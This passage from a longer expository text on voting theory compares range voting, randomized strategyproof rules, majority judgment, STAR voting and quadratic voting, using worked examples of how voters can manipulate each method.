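Trimming would make it harder for an organised bloc to decide an election, but not impossible. If officials discarded the ten highest and ten lowest scores for each candidate in the 100-voter example, they would remove ten of the bloc's scores and ten of the majority's, and the bloc would need 29 voters instead of 24. Discarding more scores would raise that number further, until only the median was left and the bloc needed about half the voters.

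Review websites face campaigns in which thousands of people give a film or a game the lowest rating, sometimes over a political quarrel. IMDb, the film database, publishes a weighted average and keeps the formula secret. Steam, an online games shop, announced in 2019 that it would leave bursts of off-topic reviews out of its scores. These campaigns show that people do coordinate extreme ratings when it takes almost no effort. Websites can discount ratings they find suspicious, but election officials can't throw out a valid ballot because they doubt the voter's motives.

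Lomax describes range voting as untried in public elections, so nobody has been able to measure how many members of a campaign would follow its instructions or how quickly the other side would respond. The 2004 exit poll was far too small to show whether one side's supporters exaggerated their scores more than the other's.

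## Whether any voting rule can get strength of preference reported truthfully

Trimming an average reduces what a voter gains by exaggerating, but doesn't eliminate it. With a better way of counting, a voter who thinks a candidate deserves a 6 might do best to write 6. That depends on whether the problem with range voting is how it adds up the scores or that it asks voters how strongly they feel.

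A voting rule that doesn't use chance can be strategyproof only if it ignores strength of preference completely, as Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues (2016) point out in *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms*. Suppose everybody else's ballots are fixed, and a voter elects Bell by writing 10, 6, 0 for Arden, Bell and Cole, but would elect Arden by writing 10, 2, 0. If 10, 6, 0 is her honest ballot, she prefers Arden to Bell, so she does better by writing 10, 2, 0. The same reasoning applies to any two ballots that rank the candidates in the same order but elect different winners, whether officials add the scores, take medians or use a more elaborate method.

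### Honesty at the price of risk

A rule that uses chance can do better, because how strongly a voter feels affects which gamble she prefers. (This needs at least three candidates. With two, everyone who prefers Arden wants the largest possible chance of Arden, however mild the preference.)

Ehlers and colleagues give an example with one voter. She gives her first choice 1, her last choice 0 and her second choice some score t in between. Officials then elect her first choice with probability 1/2 − t²/4, her second with probability t/2, and her last with probability 1/2 − t/2 + t²/4. For a voter who values Arden at 10, Bell at 6 and Cole at 0, the possible ballots work out like this:

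| Bell's score out of 10 | Arden wins | Bell wins | Cole wins | Her average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 5.0 |
| 6 (honest) | 41% | 30% | 29% | **5.9** |
| 10 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 5.5 |

Raising Bell's score makes Bell more likely to win but lowers the chances of both Arden and Cole, at rates set so that the voter does best by scoring Bell honestly. On the scale from 0 to 1, writing t when her true score is u lowers her expected utility by (u − t)²/4.

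In a real election, officials could draw one voter's ballot at random and apply this lottery to it. This method would be strategyproof and would use strength of preference, but it would give that voter's least favourite candidate a 29 percent chance of winning. Towns would be unlikely to accept that in a mayoral election.

### What the continuity theorem rules out

The main theorem in this area is that a voting rule that gets truthful reports can't use strength of preference if it satisfies a smoothness condition, even if it picks the winner by lottery. Ehlers and colleagues proved this for rules without payments, and a later version appeared as *Continuity and incentive compatibility in cardinal mechanisms* (2020). They assume that each voter wants the highest average satisfaction and may have any utilities that fit their ranking.

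The condition is *uniform continuity*. For any tolerance, say one percentage point, there must be some distance such that if two lists of utilities have the same order and are closer together than that distance, the rule gives them chances that differ by less than the tolerance. The same distance has to work for every pair of lists.

The proof compares a voter with utilities of 10, 6 and 0 to a voter with utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0. They have the same preferences over gambles, so a strategyproof rule can give them different lotteries only if both are indifferent between the two. Continuity excludes that case too. Dividing all of a voter's utilities by the same positive number therefore doesn't change the lottery.

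Dividing 10, 6, 0 and 10, 2, 0 by 10,000 gives 0.001, 0.0006, 0 and 0.001, 0.0002, 0, which are almost identical. By uniform continuity, the rule must treat these smaller versions almost identically, and by the first step, it treats each exactly as it treats the original. Dividing by larger and larger numbers removes any remaining difference, so the two voters must get the same lottery, and only the order of their preferences counts.

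The result does not apply to the lottery in the table, which is continuous but not uniformly continuous. When all the utilities are close to zero, a tiny change in them can change the chances a lot. For rules that are merely continuous, Ehlers and colleagues prove a weaker result, that the rule can use the relative sizes of the gaps between a voter's utilities, but not how much she cares overall.

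Heo and Manjunath (2025), in *Ordinality in Random Allocation*, call the uniform condition strong and explain that it has this effect because utilities can shrink towards zero. On a normalised ballot they can't, since the best candidate always gets the top score. The theorem is therefore a weaker objection to scored ballots than it first seems. It implies that no smooth, strategyproof rule without payments can distinguish a voter with utilities of 100, 50 and 0 from one with 52, 51 and 50, but normalising already erases that difference.

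Heo and Manjunath reach a similar conclusion using a weaker continuity condition, but only for three people sharing out three objects, and with extra assumptions.

### When voters can only guess about one another

Economists often use a weaker standard than strategyproofness. A rule is *Bayesian incentive-compatible* if honesty gives a voter the best result on average when she expects the others to be honest and knows only how likely their various opinions are.

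Range voting fails even this test. Ehlers and colleagues show that electing the candidate with the highest total utility gives voters a reason to misreport if they think any combination of opinions is possible and don't infer other people's opinions from their own. A voter can raise her favourite's chances by reporting double her real utilities.

Other rules can use strength of preference without giving voters an incentive to misreport it. Kim (2013), in *Ordinal Versus Cardinal Voting Rules*, proves that at least one such rule gives more total satisfaction, on average, than any ranked rule if there are at least five voters, their opinions are independent draws from the same distribution, and no candidate has an advantage at the start.

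Kim's example with two voters shows how such a rule works. Each voter values her first choice at 1, her last at 0, and her second anywhere in between with equal likelihood. On the ballot, she gives her second choice either 0.854 or 0.354, and the highest total wins. Choosing the higher score changes the chances as follows:

- Her favourite's falls by 14.2 percentage points.
- Her second choice's rises by 20.1 points.
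- Her last choice's falls by 5.9 points.

The higher score is therefore better for her only if she values her second choice at more than 14.2/20.1, or 0.707, of her favourite. The two scores are also the fairest ones to count, because 0.854 is the average value for voters above that cut-off and 0.354 is the average for those below it.

The two voters' combined satisfaction averages 1.625 under Kim's rule and 1.583 under the Borda count, the best rule here that uses ranked ballots. Always electing the candidate with the highest honest total would give 1.639. Kim's rule therefore makes up three-quarters of the difference between the Borda count and that maximum, though the difference is small.

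This rule adds up scores, as range voting does, so adding scores doesn't by itself make voters lie. Voters answer truthfully because the scale is coarser, with only two middle scores, each set to suit the voters who ought to pick it.

Kim's result doesn't contradict the continuity theorem, because Kim's rule doesn't satisfy even ordinary continuity. Under that rule, a voter who values her second choice at 0.706 gives it the low score and one who values it at 0.708 gives it the high score, and her favourite's chances are 14 points lower in the second case. Kim's weaker standard of honesty doesn't explain the difference, since Ehlers and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for that standard too.

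The assumption that no candidate starts ahead is harder to accept. It means that a voter has no idea which race will be close, and so has little to be strategic about, but opinion polls give voters that information. In another of Kim's examples, both voters know that two of the three candidates are popular, and then even the Borda count gives a voter reason to lie. Kim also cites a theorem by Majumdar and Sen, two of Ehlers's co-authors. It shows that, in almost every case where some rankings are more likely than others, a ranked rule that doesn't use chance and elects any candidate whom everybody ranks first can be incentive-compatible only if it is a dictatorship.

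With more than three candidates, the rule in Kim's proof differs from a ranked rule only if all the voters have the same top three. That is enough to prove that the rule does better, but the gain would be negligible in a large electorate.

### How much satisfaction a strategyproof rule can guarantee

Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2018), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, still require that no voter can gain by misreporting, and ask how much total utility is lost as a result. They scale each voter's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and take the highest total for any candidate as the ideal, which range voting would achieve if voters reported these utilities honestly. They then look for strategyproof lotteries whose expected total is a large share of the ideal even in the worst possible election.

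Their own rule for m candidates elects a candidate completely at random three times in four. Otherwise, officials draw a ballot at random and elect one of that voter's √m favourites, also at random. This guarantees at least 0.37 × m^(−3/4) of the ideal. With 1,000 candidates, that is about 0.2 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for always choosing a candidate at random. With 53 candidates or fewer, always choosing at random has the better guarantee.

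They also prove that no strategyproof ranked rule can guarantee more than a constant times m^(−2/3) when there are enough voters. The proof relies on an awkward election, which looks like this with 1,001 candidates:

- One candidate, X, faces 1,000 rivals.
- A thousand voters each give 1 to a different rival, almost nothing to the other rivals and 0 to X.
- A hundred more voters each value X at almost 1, but each likes ten of the rivals very slightly better, and no two of the hundred choose the same rival.

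X's total is about 100 and no other candidate's is more than about 2, so honest range voting elects X. But Gibbard proved in 1977 that every strategyproof ranked rule is a mixture of rules that use only one ballot and rules that choose between two candidates. If officials draw one ballot at random, the chance that it belongs to one of X's hundred admirers is one in eleven. X is eleventh on that ballot and can't have more than a one-in-eleven chance of winning from it, because otherwise the voter would gain by swapping X with a candidate ranked higher. X therefore wins less than once in a hundred elections, and the winner's average total is below 3, compared with about 100 if X always won. Picking two candidates and holding a vote between them does no better, because X is hardly ever one of the two.

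*Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes* (Lee, 2019) raised the guarantee to the order of m^(−2/3), matching the ceiling for ranked rules. Under the rule that achieves this, officials draw a ballot at random and toss a coin. On heads they elect that voter's favourite, and on tails they elect one of her top m^(1/3) candidates at random. With 1,000 candidates, that means one of her top ten.

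The ceiling applies only to ranked rules and to rules that consult a single random ballot, so it does not settle the question, although Lee says it does. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen list as an open problem whether other scored rules can do better. The only limit they prove for every strategyproof rule, in elections where no voter gives two candidates the same score, is that none can guarantee 94 percent of the ideal.

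With three candidates, scores do help. The best strategyproof ranked rule guarantees somewhere between 61.6 and 64.1 percent of the ideal in a large electorate. A scored rule guarantees 66 percent, by electing a random voter's favourite 29 percent of the time and otherwise running a lottery much like the one in the table. These figures are for the worst possible election, and ordinary elections would do better. But a gain of a few percentage points won't persuade a public that objects to choosing a mayor by lottery.

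### Majority judgment

Reformers who want a usable method accept some dishonesty and try to limit its effects. Balinski and Laraki do this with *majority judgment*, in which voters grade each candidate on a scale of words such as Excellent, Very Good and Good, and the candidate with the highest median grade wins. The median is the middle grade when a candidate's grades are listed from best to worst.

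If two candidates have the same median, the method compares the next grades out from the middle. In 2015 a six-member jury at Université Paris-Dauphine used it to rank students for doctoral fellowships. One student had one Excellent, four Very Goods and a Good. Another had two Excellents, two Very Goods, a Good and a Passable. Both medians were Very Good. The next grades out on either side were both Very Good for the first student, and Excellent and Good for the second. The method ranks closer agreement higher, so the first student came out ahead.

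A voter who already grades a candidate above the median can't raise the median by giving a higher grade. In the 55–45 election, where 45 exaggerators beat 55 candid voters under range voting, A's median is 10 because 55 people gave A a 10, and the other 45 can't change it.

The same feature makes strength of preference matter much less. In the town with the rubbish tip, Arden's median is 10 and Bell's is 8, so the tip goes ahead, however badly it hurts the 45 people next to it.

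Rob Lanphier devised a much-quoted counterexample in 1998, with 99 voters and scores from 0 to 100. The advocates' page *On Balinski & Laraki's "majority judgment" median-based range-like voting scheme* reproduces it:

| Voters | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 100 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 50 | 51 | 100 | 0 |
| 49 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| **Median** | 50 | **51** | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **74.25** | 26.25 | 1.01 | 49.49 |

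Ninety-eight of the 99 voters prefer A to B, most of them by about 50 points, but B wins because the one voter who slightly prefers B is exactly in the middle of both lists.

The example relies on the long scale. If 49, 50, 51 and 52 all counted as the same verbal grade, A and B would tie on the median and A would win the tie-break easily. Balinski and Laraki's short scales therefore make this kind of accident less likely, but they don't rule it out, because it can still happen at the boundary between any two grades.

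Median scoring has another failure, which doesn't need a long scale. Suppose five voters give A scores of 9, 6, 5, 3 and 0, and give B 9, 7, 4, 2 and 0. A wins by a median of 5 to 4. If two more voters each give A a 9 and B a 7, A's median rises to 6 but B's rises to 7, so B wins. The two new voters prefer A, and A would have won if they had stayed at home. This can't happen under range voting, provided that everybody scores every candidate.

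Balinski and Laraki claim that their method resists manipulation better than any other. Their proof that voters do best by scoring honestly covers electorates that are "polarized" between two candidates, where the higher a voter scores one, the lower she scores the other. Many voters don't score candidates this way. Suppose A's median is 6 and B's is 5. A voter who honestly scores them 8 and 4 can't help A by exaggerating. But a voter who honestly scores them 8 and 7 can, by lowering B's score from above B's median to below it. If only A and B can win, no supporter of A loses anything by giving A the top score and B the bottom score. Each time some of them do, the medians move, which gives other voters a reason to exaggerate too.

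### STAR voting

STAR voting, which Wolk and her co-authors propose, uses the score totals only to choose two finalists. The finalist scored higher on more ballots then wins the runoff.

A runoff between two finalists gives voters a reason to use the middle of the scale. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 5 and a voter likes Arden best, then Bell, then Cole. If she writes 5, 5, 0 and the finalists are Arden and Bell, her ballot doesn't affect the runoff. If she writes 5, 4, 0, her ballot counts as a full vote for Arden in that runoff, and Bell loses only one point in the first round. But the 4 mainly records her order, since she might write it whether she likes Bell nearly as much as Arden or hardly more than Cole.

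The runoff also discards strength of preference at the last step. In the town election, Bell leads the totals by 890 to 595, but Arden wins the runoff by 55 to 45. This stops voters who exaggerate from overriding a majority, but it necessarily stops minorities with a real grievance too.

Since totals still choose the finalists, voters can gain by manipulating who gets in. Suppose 100 voters honestly score the candidates like this:

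| Voters | Arden | Bell | Cole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 35 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 25 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| **Total** | **270** | **330** | 125 |

Bell beats Arden in the runoff by 60 to 40. Suppose Arden's 40 voters instead score Arden 5, Bell 0 and Cole 4. Bell's total falls to 250 and Cole's rises to 285, so Arden meets Cole in the runoff and wins 75 to 25. These voters have scored Cole, whom they like least, above Bell, their second choice. They could not have won by keeping to their true order of preference, because Cole would then have stayed behind Bell.

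Under range voting, the same 40 voters could elect Arden by lowering Bell to 0, which exaggerates their preferences without reversing their order. With three candidates, a voter never gains by reversing her order under range voting, but sometimes does under STAR.

The trick is risky, though. It works only if at least 35 of the 40 take part. And if Bell's 35 supporters respond by lowering Arden's score to 0, Arden drops out and Cole, the candidate the 40 like least, beats Bell in the runoff by 65 to 35.

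### Charging for strength

The theorems about order and strength all assume that voters don't pay. If voters can be charged, officials can choose the option with the greatest total benefit and still make honest reporting each voter's best strategy. The standard method, named after the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, charges a voter whose report changes the result for what the change costs everybody else. A voter who exaggerates enough to change the result then pays more than the change is worth to her. But because the method measures benefit in money, it gives more weight to people who can afford to pay.

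*Quadratic voting* charges for votes in credits rather than money. Each voter gets the same budget, say 100 credits, to spend across several questions. Casting x votes on a question costs x² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4, and three cost 9.

Suppose the town votes on the rubbish tip and a swimming pool together. The 55 people outside the district care about the pool a third more than about the tip, so each spends 64 credits to cast 8 votes on the pool and the other 36 to cast 6 votes for the tip. The 45 who live next to the tip each spend all 100 credits to cast 10 votes against it. The tip loses by 450 votes to 330.

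Voters divide their credits because the cost of votes on a question is the square of their number. If every vote cost 1 credit, each person would put all 100 on the question that mattered more to her, for the same reason that range voters go to the ends of the scale. Under the square rule, a voter with eight votes on the pool and six on the tip would need 17 credits for a ninth pool vote, so she would have to give up her sixth tip vote and most of her fifth. If a vote is equally likely to decide either question, a voter does best by casting votes in proportion to her stakes.

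This works only if credits are worth something elsewhere. If the tip is the only question, nobody has a reason to save credits, so everybody casts 10 votes and the tip wins by 550 to 450, as it would under majority rule.

In an election for a single office with several candidates, voters could spread their credits among the candidates and cast votes for or against each. But a voter who wants to win then casts votes in proportion to what an extra point for each candidate is worth to her, which depends on how likely each near-tie is. Suppose she values A at 10, B at 6 and C at 0, and thinks a near-tie between A and B is five times as likely as either of the others. With 100 credits, she does best to cast about 8.2 votes for A, 3.8 against B and 4.4 against C. Her ballot makes B look almost as bad as C, although the value she puts on B is closer to A's than to C's.

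Organised groups can also exploit the system by trading votes. Suppose one voter cares only about the tip and another only about the pool. Acting alone, each uses 100 credits to cast 10 votes for her own cause. If they agree to help each other, both can cast 7 votes on each question, using 98 credits apiece, and each cause gets 14 votes. Ten people with ten different causes could each use 90 credits to cast 3 votes for every cause, and each cause would get 30 votes instead of 10.
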